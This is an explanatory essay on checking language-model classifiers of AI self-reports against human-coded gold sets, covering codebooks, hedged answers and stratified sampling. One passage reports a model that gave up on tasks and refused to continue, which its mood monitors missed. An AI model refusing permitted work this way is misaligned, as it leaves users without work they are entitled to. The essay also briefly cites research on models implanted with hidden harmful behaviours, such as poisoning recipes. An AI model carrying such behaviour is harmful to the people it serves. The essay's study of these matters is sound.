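# Validating language-model classifiers of AI self-reports against human-coded gold sets

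## What the classifier does and what a gold set can test

An AI self-report is a statement that an AI system makes about its own states, experience or preferences. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, readily produce such statements when asked whether they feel anything or what they would rather be doing. Researchers who study self-reports usually ask open questions, collect hundreds or thousands of answers, and sort them into a few categories to count them. Often a second language model does the sorting by following written instructions to label each answer. This second model is the classifier, which researchers also call an "LLM judge" (LLM is short for large language model).

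Researchers check the classifier's labels by comparing them with labels that human coders give to a sample of the same answers. The coders follow written rules, called the codebook, and the sample they label is called the gold set. Few studies of AI self-reports have published a full check of this kind, so much of the practical advice comes from researchers who classify other kinds of text.

### From a question to a percentage

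In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) asked seven models what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was at that moment. Before the question, each model received an instruction to focus on its own focusing, a history-writing task, a task about consciousness as a concept, or nothing. Each model was run 50 times in each condition, which produced 1,400 answers. A classifier gave each answer a 1 if it contained a clear report of subjective experience and a 0 if it contained a denial or no report. The paper includes a table of the percentage of answers scored 1. For GPT-4o, this was 100% after the instruction to focus on focusing and 0% in the other three conditions.

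The measurement goes from a question to an open answer, then to a label under a codebook, and finally to a count or comparison. The final table shows only the last of these. Each percentage in it is based on 50 answers, so changing one label moves it by two points, and the 2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet after the consciousness task comes from a single answer.

The codebook matters as much as the classifier that applies it. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, describe it as the bridge between a research question and the instructions for labelling. Berg and colleagues used two labels, and their sample denials include an answer from Claude 4 Opus that ends "I genuinely don't know". Scoring that answer 0 is correct if 0 covers everything short of a clear report, but calling it a "denial" is wrong.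 Readers therefore can't tell from a score of 0% in their table how many of the answers were flat denials.

A codebook with three labels keeps the two apart. Suppose the question is "Do you feel anything while you work on a task?" These answers are invented:

| Label | Answer |
|---|---|
| Denies | "No. I process text and produce text, and I feel nothing while I do it." |
| Hedges | "I can't tell. Something in me may work the way interest works in you, but I don't know whether I feel it." |
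| Affirms | "Yes. I enjoy a hard problem, and I feel let down when I get it wrong." |
| Hard to place | "I don't have feelings the way you do, though some problems do draw me in, and I'd be sorry to lose them." |

The last answer opens by denying feelings, but only feelings "the way you do", and the rest of the sentence expresses attraction and regret. A coder who follows the rule "a qualified denial is still a denial" will pick "denies". The same coder would pick "affirms" under the rule "code the strongest claim about the state in question", and "hedges" under the rule "mixed answers are hedges". All three rules are reasonable, so the codebook has to choose one. Otherwise, two careful coders will label the answer differently without either making a mistake.

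A hedged answer, then, neither clearly affirms nor clearly denies the state that the question is about. An answer can contain a hedge without meeting this definition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports that 93.9% of the model's interview responses contained the caveat that training might explain its positive answers. An answer with that caveat can still state a plain preference. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, used labels close to the three above (denial, uncertainty, engages) and found hedging in 6.2% of the answers to a survey about the model's own thinking. The two figures are not comparable, partly because the models and questions differ, but also because DeTure's is the share of answers labeled as hedging, while Anthropic's is the share containing a particular caveat.

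How the classifier labels hedged answers can substantially change a study's headline number. DeTure scores two turns of each conversation, giving one point for a denial and half a point for a hedge. Each model's denial rate is its average total per conversation divided by two. A model that hedged on every turn would have a denial rate of 50%, but the rate would be 100% if the classifier mistook all those hedges for denials.

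### Why researchers automate the coding

A language model asked the same question twice may give two different answers, because it picks each word partly at random. Researchers therefore want to know how often each answer appears over many runs. They also want to test several wordings and several models, which multiplies the number of answers to label. DeTure collected 4,595 conversations from 115 models and needed labels for two turns in each, or 9,190 turns. At a minute per turn, which is a guess and probably too low for mixed answers, one coder would need about 153 hours. Researchers would need a second coder to check whether people agree on the labels, which would double the hours. Anthropic ran about 25 interviews on each of 41 questions for Mythos 5.1, or roughly a thousand conversations of several turns each for a single model.

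Automation also makes it easier to revise the codebook. If researchers find a gap in it halfway through, they can fix the instructions and relabel everything overnight, whereas human coders would have to start over. Fang and colleagues note that manual coding at scale is often inconsistent as well as slow and costly. But they also note that automation has hidden costs, such as training and repeated work on the instructions, and that manual coding can still be cheaper for smaller projects. In the first phase of *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) collected 300 answers per model, 100 for each of three prompts, and used a language model to extract keywords and themes. If the task had been to assign one of three labels, a person could have labeled one model's 300 answers in a day.

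Researchers could avoid the classifier by asking the model for a number. In its interviews, Anthropic also asks the model to rate its sentiment from 1 to 7, and Mythos 5.1's average was 4.41, a little above neutral. A rating needs no interpretation at the labelling stage, but it leaves out the model's qualifications, which make up much of Mythos 5.1's answers.

### Why the answers bear on welfare

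Some people act on these tallies, or might, because self-reports are one of the few kinds of evidence on whether an AI system has interests that matter morally, and on what those interests would be. Anthropic writes that it is "deeply uncertain" whether its Claude models have morally relevant experiences or interests. It assesses their welfare anyway, reasoning that wrongly dismissing such interests could do considerable harm and that wrongly attributing them has downsides too.

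Self-reports are weak evidence, and the people who use them tend to admit it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes "extensive" use of self-reports but warns that the model may reproduce phrases from its training data, perform the emotion that training rewarded, or follow the framing of the prompt. To treat a report as a measure of welfare, Tagliabue and Dung say they had to assume that the model can introspect its preferences, understands the question, and has some motivation to answer accurately. According to *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Robert Long, who directs the research organisation Eleos, treats self-reports with caution. He still thinks it is worth asking for them, partly because they could become more meaningful as models become more capable.

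Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, argues that self-report is the easiest evidence to get and cite, so people will use it to support far more than it can. That seems right, and it makes accurate labels important whichever side one takes. A classifier that codes "I can't tell" as "yes" records a claim of feeling that the system never made, while coding it as "no" gives reassurance that the answer didn't offer.

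### An invented study of 10,000 answers

In a hypothetical study, researchers put the question about feeling to 10 AI systems in 20 wordings, running each wording 50 times per system, and collect 10,000 answers. A classifier labels 6,000 answers "denies", 3,000 "hedges" and 1,000 "affirms". The researchers want to report that 10% of the answers affirm feeling, and to compare the systems, each of which supplied 1,000 answers.

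Before they do, they draw a simple random sample of 400 of the 10,000 answers for the gold set, so each answer has a 4% chance of selection. Human coders label the 400 using the same codebook, without seeing the classifier's labels. At a minute per answer, this takes one coder less than seven hours, compared with 167 hours for the full set.

The sample should have roughly the same mix of labels as the full set. On average, it will contain 240 answers that the classifier labelled "denies", 120 labelled "hedges" and 40 labelled "affirms". The number labelled "affirms" will fall between 28 and 52 in about 95% of draws. The headline claim is about affirmations, so it rests on the label with the fewest answers to check. Each system also contributes only about 40 answers, which is little evidence for judging whether the classifier misreads that system's style.

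### Repeatability, agreement and truth

Asking whether a classifier is reliable can mean asking whether it gives the same labels on repeated runs, whether it agrees with people, or whether the self-reports are true. Researchers need different evidence to answer each question, and the gold set tests only whether the classifier agrees with people.

Researchers can test repeatability without human coders by running the classifier again on the same answers and counting how many labels change. Some labels will change because small differences in settings, computing environment or the wording of the instructions can alter a language model's output. Fang and colleagues also warn that companies may update a commercial model without announcing it. Recording the model version and the exact instructions helps, though an old version may no longer be available. The classifier's repeatability is easy to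 confuse with the consistency of the system under study. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 7.53 out of 10 for consistency across repeated interviews. That score measures how far the interviewed model held to its positions, not whether the language model that did the scoring would give the same score twice.

Repeatability is easy to achieve and is only weak evidence that a classifier works. A useless classifier that labelled every answer "denies" would be perfectly repeatable. Poor repeatability, however, limits how closely a classifier can agree with the gold set. Suppose two runs over the 400 answers differ on 40 of them. At most one of the two labels for each of those 40 answers can match the human label, so the two runs together contain at least 40 mismatches, or 20 per run on average. Average agreement with the gold set then cannot exceed 95%, however good the codebook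 is.

The researchers compare the classifier's labels with the gold set to measure how well it agrees with people. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers that get the same label from both. If the human coders label 240 of the 400 answers "denies", a classifier that gives every answer that label scores 60%, so researchers also use coefficients that correct for chance. Researchers often include a few labelled answers in the classifier's instructions as examples. The comparison is fair only if these examples come from outside the gold set, because otherwise the classifier is tested on some answers whose labels it has already been given.

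The gold set records how particular people read the answers under a particular codebook, and Fang and colleagues caution that even careful gold labels may contain errors. They add that if human coders reach only moderate agreement with one another, near-perfect agreement from a language model is not a realistic target. In their running example, four expert coders rated how specific students' study goals were and reached agreement above 0.85. Coders may agree less on AI self-reports, because a statement like "some problems do draw me in" is harder to code than a goal like "Read all five articles by Friday".

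Human coding cannot establish whether a self-report is true, because the coders see only the text the classifier sees, not the system that produced it. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested tools that get a model to describe its hidden behaviour, using models with known, deliberately implanted behaviours, such as adding a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes. On the behaviours where an earlier tool failed, more than 95% of the models' reports described behaviours other than the implanted ones. A human coder and a classifier could still agree on what every one of those false reports said.

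There is no answer key for whether a model has experiences. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) therefore looked for evidence beyond the models' text. They asked models from three families more than a hundred questions about consciousness and subjective experience, and the models consistently denied being sentient. They then applied detectors trained on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and found no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. This method tests only whether a model in some functional sense believes its denial, which could be sincere but mistaken.

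Šekrst writes, "A report is data, and what the report says is a hypothesis." Šekrst argues that the report supports the hypothesis only if it is about the system that produces it and depends on the state it describes. None of the models in that study met both conditions, but they had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the result does not show whether the largest systems would. The argument also applies to denials. If training installed the sentence "I have no feelings", then 6,000 correctly labelled copies of it are evidence about the training, not about whether the model has feelings.

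## How studies of AI self-reports have checked their classifiers

Berg and colleagues tested seven models under four conditions. They published the classifier's full instructions and samples of the answers it scored, so readers can compare the instructions with a few sentences from each model.

### One classifier and 1,400 answers

In each trial, the classifier read only the question about direct subjective experience and the model's answer, without the opening instruction or anything the model wrote earlier. This was a sensible precaution, because a classifier that saw the opening instruction might have scored answers by the condition they came from.

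An answer scored 1, as a report of experience, if it gave even a "minimal direct description of an experiential state." It scored 0 if it discussed the question only intellectually, without speaking in the first person. The instructions had no rule for an answer that describes something like a state and then expresses doubt about it.

Berg and colleagues write in an appendix that their classifier's results showed minimal variance across runs on "benchmark examples", but they do not give the number of examples or the variance. This checks only repeatability. The October 2025 version of the paper gives no figure for agreement with human coders.

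A later experiment in the same paper used a judge that scored models' reflections on paradoxes from 1 to 5 for introspective quality. The researchers report stable "scoring distributions" across repeated runs. This is even weaker evidence, because two runs can produce the same number of 1s, 2s and 3s while assigning them to different answers.

The researchers also repeated the main experiment with five wordings of the instruction to focus on focusing, running each wording 20 times per model, and the rates of reported experience stayed high. This is evidence that the effect does not depend on one prompt, but it does not test the accuracy of the classifier, which would presumably misread the same kind of answer under every wording.

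### The scores for Claude 4 Opus

In the three control conditions, six of the models gave 900 answers in total, and the classifier scored one as a report of experience. It scored 102 of Claude 4 Opus's 150 control answers as reports. The table shows these scores beside phrases from the sample answers, which Berg and colleagues present as representative.

| Opening instruction to Claude 4 Opus | Answers scored 1, out of 50 | From a printed sample |
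|---|---|---|
| Focus on focusing | 50 | "awareness folded into awareness" |
| Write history | 41 | "I cannot locate subjective experience here" |
| Generate ideas about consciousness | 11 | "I don't know if there is subjective experience" |
| None | 50 | "I cannot verify or deny the presence of qualia" |

The score and the sample in the last row are inconsistent. A score of 50 out of 50 means the classifier gave every answer a 1, so if the quoted sentence comes from one of those answers, the answer containing it also got a 1. ("Qualia" is the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience.) The other sample from that condition includes the words "whether it feels like anything remains unclear". Neither sentence reports an experience under the classifier's instructions.

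Either the samples are unrepresentative or the classifier counted hedged answers as reports. The samples are fragments, and the rest of each answer may have contained a plain claim of experience. It seems somewhat more likely that the classifier misread hedges, since the researchers offered these fragments as typical, but that is an inference from a handful of sentences. The classifier cannot have counted every hedge as a report, because it scored 39 of the 50 answers that followed the consciousness task as 0, and the samples from that condition hedge in almost the same words.

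Mixed answers would fit both facts. Answers given without an opening instruction may have combined doubt with a phrase such as "a sense of engagement" (an invented example). Because the bar for a 1 was low, such a phrase would have been enough for the classifier to assign it. In that case the classifier followed its instructions, and the fault lies in the codebook.

A gold set would explain the classifier's high score on the 150 control answers from Claude 4 Opus. Two people would code the answers using the classifier's own instructions, in random order and without knowing the condition. Where both coders write 0 and the classifier wrote 1, the classifier probably misread the answer. If the coders also write 1, its instructions produced the high score. Two other coders would then label the same answers "denies", "hedges" or "affirms". If they mostly chose "affirms" for the answers given without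 an opening instruction, the printed samples were misleading. If they mostly chose "hedges", the 100% in the published table reflects doubt about experience rather than claims of it. At a minute per answer, each coder would need two and a half hours.

Berg and colleagues treat the scores as accurate. They suggest that mentioning consciousness triggers a disclaimer that Claude 4 Opus learned in training, of the form "I cannot know whether I am conscious", and that prompts without the word avoid triggering it. But the samples from the condition with no opening instruction are disclaimers of that same form. If these samples are typical, the difference between conditions that the researchers are explaining may exist only in the labels.

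The paper's main finding would hold without Claude 4 Opus, because the other six models went from almost no reports in the control conditions to between 66% and 100% after the instruction to focus on focusing. Changing hedged control answers from 1 to 0 would make Claude 4 Opus's results more like theirs, so the suspected error would have made the effect look smaller.

Human coders also need to read the answers that followed the focusing instruction. The classifier scored 33 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 50 answers as reports of experience. The printed samples from that condition include "This." and "Focus." Careful coders could disagree about whether "Focus." describes an experience or only continues the exercise.

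### Language models that grade language models

Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *Triangulating Evidence for Machine Consciousness Claims*, plan more extensively for human readers than most studies do. Their protocol, TCAS, combines a system's answers to set questions with measurements of its internal workings, tests of how its answers change under deliberate disturbance, and ratings by blinded human readers. The ratings are meant to measure how much an expressive style makes a text seem conscious. In February 2026, Hughes and Nguyen tried the protocol on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro but left out the internal measurements and the human readers.

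Hughes and Nguyen gave GPT-5.2 Pro three tasks in five wordings each. The same model then scored the 15 answers for specificity, acknowledgement of uncertainty and internal coherence, and the average was 0.889 out of 1. They name this self-scoring as a limitation, because a judge from the same family as the tested system may share its biases, and they call for human raters and judges from other families. They also gave no estimate of how likely the system was to be conscious, because their rules forbid one before human review.

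The same uncertainty about the judge affects Hughes and Nguyen's disturbance tests, in which they changed the randomness of the model's output, cut its context short, asked leading questions, and told the model to contradict itself. GPT-5.2 Pro failed to behave as predicted in all four tests, and they conclude that its scores on the set questions may be fragile. Without an independent reader, it is hard to tell how much of the change in scores came from the answers and how much from the judge. They have released the raw answers and the judge's responses, so anyone could score the 15 main answers by hand and compare the results with the judge's.

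Their scoring also gives an answer credit for acknowledging uncertainty, but under Berg and colleagues' instructions, an answer that only expresses uncertainty should get a 0. A judge that people have validated for one codebook would therefore still need to be tested on the other.

Language models fill nearly every role in the automated welfare interviews described in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 conducted about 50 interviews on each of 17 topics. Mythos Preview then rated its own sentiment, and a language-model judge rated how consistent its positions were across interviews. Anthropic divided the roles the same way for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, with Claude Opus 4.7 conducting about 40 interviews on each of 33 questions.

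For Opus 4.8, Anthropic also extracted the distinct claims from each interview and counted how often each one appeared. In 95% of interviews, for example, the model said its reports were suspect because it lacked robust introspection. Anthropic does not specify who or what extracted the claims, but it was probably a language model, since there were roughly 1,300 interviews.

Neither system card gives a figure for agreement with human readers in its account of the automated interviews. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic does report agreement between two language models. The interviewed model's ratings of its own sentiment and uncertainty were "highly correlated" with a judge model's ratings of the interview text, but Anthropic does not give the correlation.

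Anthropic also compared a judge's scores for the emotion in Mythos Preview's written answers with readings from detectors applied to the model's internal activations. The correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.46. In one answer, the model described "something that functions like resistance" and added "Not distress exactly". The judge scored the emotional expression at 1.2 out of 10, on the grounds that the model was showing curiosity and not distress, while the detectors for depression-related concepts read two standard deviations above their average. The detectors can't be used to check whether the judge interpreted the sentence correctly, because they measure activations rather than the meaning of the text. A human coder with a rule for "not exactly" could have checked the judge's interpretation.

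Anthropic used language models to monitor Mythos Preview's apparent mood during internal use, classifying it on a scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. The closest thing to a human check of these monitors happened by accident. Several users reported that the model had given up on tasks, calling them too difficult and refusing to continue, and the monitors had not picked up these cases. Anthropic gives no count, so we can't calculate a miss rate, and the codebook would have to specify whether giving up counts as negative mood.

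In the later system card, Anthropic writes that the difficulty of validating self-reports "heavily limits" its ability to assess and act on welfare concerns. Anthropic means the difficulty of finding out whether the reports reflect anything inside the model. Checking whether a judge has classified the reports correctly is much easier, and a few hundred human labels would help considerably.

### When people rate the same texts

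Two studies of related material did compare their model judges with human raters. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked 25 models to rate themselves 30 times on each of 300 items about their typical behaviour. These self-reports were numbers, so they needed no classifier. Contreras then collected 2,500 answers to ordinary user requests and had a panel of three language models rate them on five traits. On an online research platform, 151 people rated 300 of the same answers, so the comparison checks how the panel judged behaviour rather than self-reports.

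For individual answers, the correlation between the human ratings and the panel's ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, which here means caution and readiness to refuse. Contreras chose the 300 answers so that low, middling and high panel scores were all well represented, and a wide spread of scores tends to raise a correlation. But each answer had only about three human ratings, and the raters agreed with one another only modestly. This lowers the correlation, so the panel's errors do not account for the whole shortfall.

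Averaging each model's ratings raised the correlations to between 0.38 and 0.78. This is partly reassuring for self-report studies, which usually report a percentage for each model rather than a label for each answer. But a correlation shows only whether the panel and the people put the models in a similar order with similar gaps. If a judge scored every answer one point higher than people did, its scores would correlate perfectly with theirs, but any percentage based on its scores could still be far off.

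The panel also seems to have used length as a shortcut for rating verbosity. Its ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in a model's answers, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. The human raters evidently considered more than length. The judges agreed with one another fairly well on this trait (average correlation 0.66), so adding more language models to the panel might only have made the shortcut look more reliable.

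Contreras also found that models' ratings of their own responsiveness, meaning roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, correlated at 0.53 with the panel's ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones. Length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain the correlation with the panel's ratings. Contreras suggests that training may have given the judges and the models a shared standard for how a helpful assistant sounds. This pattern bears directly on Anthropic's comparison of self-ratings with a judge's ratings.

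The evidence for this is weak. It comes from 25 models and a single significance test (p = 0.042) that would not be significant after correction for the five traits, and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive. Anthropic's case also differs because its judge read interviews in which the model stated its views outright, so some agreement was to be expected. The result is still a good reason not to substitute agreement between two language models for human labels. If both models have learned to treat "I can't be certain, but I notice something like interest" as a modest denial, they will agree on it even if human readers would label it differently.

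### How to read a check on 100 pairs

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe what their internal features respond to. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the model, and a description might be "city names". These are a kind of self-description, but of mechanisms rather than experience. Each feature in the main test came with a reference description, and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored how well the new description matched it, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

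In the main text, the researchers report 81.25% agreement between the judge and humans. According to the appendix, one person looked at 100 pairs of descriptions and decided which of the two better matched its reference, or called them equally good. The judge's scores implied the same choice in 64 pairs and the opposite choice in 3. In the other 33, either the person or the judge rated the two descriptions equal, but not both. The researchers gave partial credit for near misses, which raised the agreement from 64% to 81.25%.

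Partial credit is defensible, since a tie and a slight preference are close, but the 64% is the right figure for comparison with studies that report raw agreement. The study also used only one annotator, so we can't tell whether a second person would have matched the first more often than the judge did.

A bigger problem is that the person compared two descriptions, while the judge scored each one separately, and the published results depend on those scores. Li and colleagues chose comparisons because people and the judge might start from different baselines. That is a fair worry, but absolute scores depend on the baseline, so a lenient judge can rank pairs well and still inflate every result. A study of self-reports would have the same problem if it asked people which of two answers affirms experience more strongly, then published the percentage of answers that affirm it at all.

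The researchers read 100 descriptions to which the judge had given the lowest score and looked for the cause. About 11% of these scores were mistakes by the judge, which had rejected descriptions over slight differences from the reference. Just over a quarter resulted from errors by the trained model, and another 18% involved features that are active so rarely that they are hard to describe.

The largest share, 43.5%, came from poor reference descriptions written by an automated system. One reference described a feature as technical terms about computation, but the feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". The trained model had correctly described the feature as marking comparisons or contrasts, and the judge gave that description the lowest score because it didn't match the reference.

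## Building the human-coded gold set

A gold set can be wrong in the same way as those reference descriptions. Researchers can prevent most of this by working in the right order. They first finish the codebook, draw the sample, and train the coders on answers outside the sample. The coders then label the sample alone and blind. The researchers keep every individual label, settle the disagreements, and lock the set before anyone starts improving the classifier's prompt. Any decision they make after seeing the classifier's labels for the gold answers can bias the gold set towards the classifier.

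### A codebook that stops changing

For each label, coders need a definition, rules for the borderline cases they will meet, and examples on both sides of the line. An entry for "hedges" might read as follows (the wording is invented):

> An answer is coded "hedges" if it leaves open whether the system has the state asked about, or if it denies the human form of the state but claims some other form. A general caveat does not make an answer a hedge, so "Yes, I enjoy it, though my training may be why I say so" is coded "affirms".

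The last rule settles the answer that denied feelings "the way you do" and then admitted that some problems "draw me in".

In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) had two coders sort 150 synthetic interviews with refugees by the speaker's main need. They needed rules for cases that fit two categories. Under their codebook, if discrimination keeps someone from getting medical treatment, the need is coded as inclusion rather than medical treatment. They gave the language models the same wording as the coders, so a mismatch between the two could not come from different definitions.

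Two people can test a draft of the coding rules by coding 50 answers separately, comparing their labels, revising the rules and repeating with 50 new answers. They can finalize the wording once they disagree only about how to read particular answers, not about which rule applies.

Coders should practise on answers that will not enter the gold set, because they discuss practice answers with one another and so do not label them independently. Researchers can collect a few hundred extra answers, for practice and for work on the classifier's prompt, by putting the same questions to the same model versions again.

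### How many hedged answers the sample contains

Suppose that coders using the finished codebook would label 20% of the 10,000 answers in the invented study as hedged. A simple random sample of 400 then contains about 80 hedged answers. If the classifier also labels 40 of those 80 "hedges", its recall on hedged answers is 50%, and the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 80) ≈ 0.11, or about 11 percentage points either way.

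With only 10 hedged answers in the sample, the same formula gives 31 points. The true recall could then be anywhere from 19% to 81%, which tells the researchers almost nothing. The margin depends on the number of hedged answers, so "validated on 400 answers" is not very informative unless the researchers also report how many of the 400 were hedged. Getting the margin down to 5 points would take about 384 hedged answers, or some 1,900 random ones. (A formal test of whether the classifier can replace a coder needs its own calculation.)

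When a label is rare, coders have to read a large random sample to find enough examples of it. In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), economists at the Reserve Bank of Australia checked a language model that identified paragraphs about wages in notes from meetings with firms. The model put only 7% of paragraphs in that class, so a random sample of 600 would have contained about 42 of them. The economists instead used stratified sampling, which divides the full set into groups, called strata, and draws at random from each. Their strata were ten bands of the model's score, and they drew the same number of paragraphs from each band.

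### Equal draws and unequal weights

The researchers in the invented study can use the classifier's own labels as strata. Its first run labelled 3,000 answers "hedges". After they put the finished codebook into the prompt, including the rule about caveats, it labels 7,400 answers "denies", 1,250 "hedges" and 1,350 "affirms". They draw 150 answers from each label, and coders who can't see the classifier's labels produce these (invented) results:

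| Classifier's label | Full set | Sample | Weight | Coders: denies | Coders: hedges | Coders: affirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies | 7,400 | 150 | 49.3 | 135 | 15 | 0 |
| Hedges | 1,250 | 150 | 8.3 | 24 | 120 | 6 |
| Affirms | 1,350 | 150 | 9.0 | 15 | 30 | 105 |

Each sampled answer's weight is the size of its stratum divided by the number of answers drawn from that stratum. A sampled denial has a weight of 7,400 / 150, or about 49.3, so it stands for about 49 answers in the full set, while a sampled hedge stands for about 8.

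Applying the weights lowers the classifier's estimated recall on hedged answers from 73% to 50%. The coders labelled 165 answers in the sample "hedges", and the classifier agreed on 120 of them, which gives the unweighted 73%. Those 120 represent 1,000 answers in the full set, and the 30 that the classifier called affirmations represent 270. The 15 it called denials have a weight of 49.3 each, so they represent 740. The full set therefore contains an estimated 2,010 hedged answers, and the classifier labelled about 1,000 of them, or 50%, correctly.

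Ignoring the weights can also understate the classifier's performance. Raw agreement is 80% in the unweighted sample and 86% after weighting, because the sample contains too few of the easy denials. The estimated share of hedged answers is 37% without weighting and 20% with it. Only precision stays the same. The coders agreed with the classifier on 120 of the 150 answers it labelled "hedges", and all 150 have the same weight, so precision is 80% either way.

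Researchers need to weight the counts before calculating recall. The central bank's paper includes a formula that averages the scores from each stratum, weighted by stratum size, but using it here would give a badly wrong result. Recall on hedged answers is 100% within the "hedges" stratum and 0% within the other two because of how the researchers defined the strata. The weighted average of those figures is 12.5%, which doesn't measure how many hedged answers the classifier finds.

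### Where to spend the labels

Coders' time is sometimes better spent on a sample drawn in proportion to group size than on equal draws from each group. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated partial checks of a language model's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions with known solutions. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checked answers, estimates of the model's accuracy were typically off by 4.56 percentage points when they drew the same number from every group, and by 2.46 points when they drew in proportion to group size.

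The reason is in the formula for the variance of a stratified estimate. Each stratum contributes roughly

(its share of the full set)² × (the variance within it) / (the number of answers drawn from it).

Drawing the same number of answers from each stratum leaves a large stratum with too few. This matters because the variance of the overall estimate depends on the square of each stratum's share, so a large stratum counts heavily. In the invented study, denials make up 74% of the full set but only a third of the sample.

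Equal draws worked better for the central bank's economists. They simulated 1,000 samples of 600 paragraphs, and the variance of their recall estimate fell from 0.034 with random sampling to 0.014 with 60 paragraphs from each band. But their largest band held low-scoring paragraphs, which were very rarely about wages. By contrast, a classifier that mistakes hedged answers for denials puts them in its largest stratum.

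The approximate 95% margins below, in percentage points, come from the invented results above. All three designs use 450 answers.

| Design | Raw agreement | Recall on hedged answers | Precision of "hedges" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | ±3 | ±10 | ±10 |
| 150 from each label | ±4 | ±9 | ±6 |
| 250 denials, 100 hedges, 100 affirmations | ±3 | ±8 | ±8 |

Equal draws greatly improve the estimate of precision but barely improve the estimate of recall on hedged answers, which is probably the researchers' main concern. Moving 100 labels to the denials gives a better balance. A simple random sample is a reasonable choice for a small team because it needs no weights, which a team could forget to apply.

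*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) examines the related problem of how many answers people should review when a model has already rated all of them. Reviewing different strata at different rates saves the most labels when the model predicts human ratings well in some strata and poorly in others. Researchers rarely know in advance how well the model will predict ratings in each stratum, but the practice answers can give them a rough idea.

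The weights stay valid if the researchers later change the prompt. An answer drawn from the 7,400 denials keeps its weight of 49.3 even if the new prompt labels it "hedges", because the weight depends on how the answer entered the sample. The researchers would then need to use the weights when estimating the precision of the new "hedges" label too.

### Answers on which two classifiers disagree

Another way to find difficult answers is to run two classifiers and have people read the cases where their labels differ. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how well language models infer a speaker's attributes from short texts, an expert re-labelled a subset chosen for disagreements between people and models. Human coders had made some of the mistakes. For example, they had missed the label "vegetarian", which the model had assigned, for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

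Having coders read only the answers on which two classifiers disagree can reveal gaps in a codebook, but it is a poor way to estimate an error rate. Suppose the classifiers disagree on 1,200 of 10,000 answers, coders read only those 1,200, and the classifier under test is right on half of them. From these labels alone, its agreement with the coders over the full set could be as low as 6% or as high as 94%. Choi and colleagues give the general formula for such bounds. The true figure is presumably near the upper end, but two language models can misread an answer in the same way, and coders would never see that answer.

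Testing a classifier on answers selected because its label disagreed with another label is also circular. The sample will contain a disproportionate share of that classifier's likely errors, so a rival that played no part in the selection will tend to look better than it is. Researchers can fix this by also sampling answers on which the classifiers agree. If they draw 225 of the 1,200 disagreements and 225 of the 8,800 agreements, they have an ordinary stratified sample, with weights of 5.3 and 39.1.

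### A check on one model in one condition

Weighting cannot repair a sample that leaves out most of the study. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether four language models warn users that a correlation may not be causal. Claude Opus 4.7 judged 480 answers on a scale from 0 to 3, and a score of 2 or more counted as cautious. Each model was cautious in 92% to 100% of its answers when the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, but in 7% to 18% when it asked for business advice.

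To validate the judge, Okumura scored 50 randomly chosen answers without seeing the judge's scores. The two matched on 90% of them, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of .786. All 50 answers came from Claude Opus 4.7 in the business condition, so the judge was scoring its own model's answers. No human checked the other seven combinations of model and condition.

Even within that condition, the check contained few cautious answers. The judge had found 11 among the model's 60 answers, so a random sample of 50 would include about nine, and ten of the 11 came from the same scenario. The kappa is therefore mainly evidence that the judge can recognise a lack of caution in business advice. The main result, a drop of more than 80 points, is too large to be explained by ordinary judging errors, but such errors could explain a difference of ten points. Okumura acknowledges that the check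 does not guarantee validity across models and conditions.

A self-report study would repeat this mistake if it checked the classifier only on answers given without an opening instruction and then reported the effect of an instruction to focus on focusing. Fang and colleagues recommend stratifying the gold set by any subgroup researchers plan to compare. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) follows this approach. For each of three judged scores, the researchers drew 15 items from each of nine models and spread them evenly across the judge's labels. They warn that the resulting agreement figures describe this deliberately balanced sample, not the judge's average performance on everything it scored.

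### Coding blind

Coders should not know which model wrote an answer, which condition it came from or how the classifier labelled it. A coder who has read that one company's models tend to claim feelings may read such claims into ambiguous sentences from those models. Researchers can replace model and company names with a neutral word, shuffle the answers, and show coders only the text the classifier receives. Some answers will still reveal their condition through their style, as one containing the phrase "awareness folded into awareness" probably would.

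The most damaging thing to show human coders is the classifier's label. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured the effect of such labels in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers. In its main part, five workers coded each of 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccines and health, choosing from 20 themes. Some workers saw only the text, while others also saw themes suggested by GPT-4.

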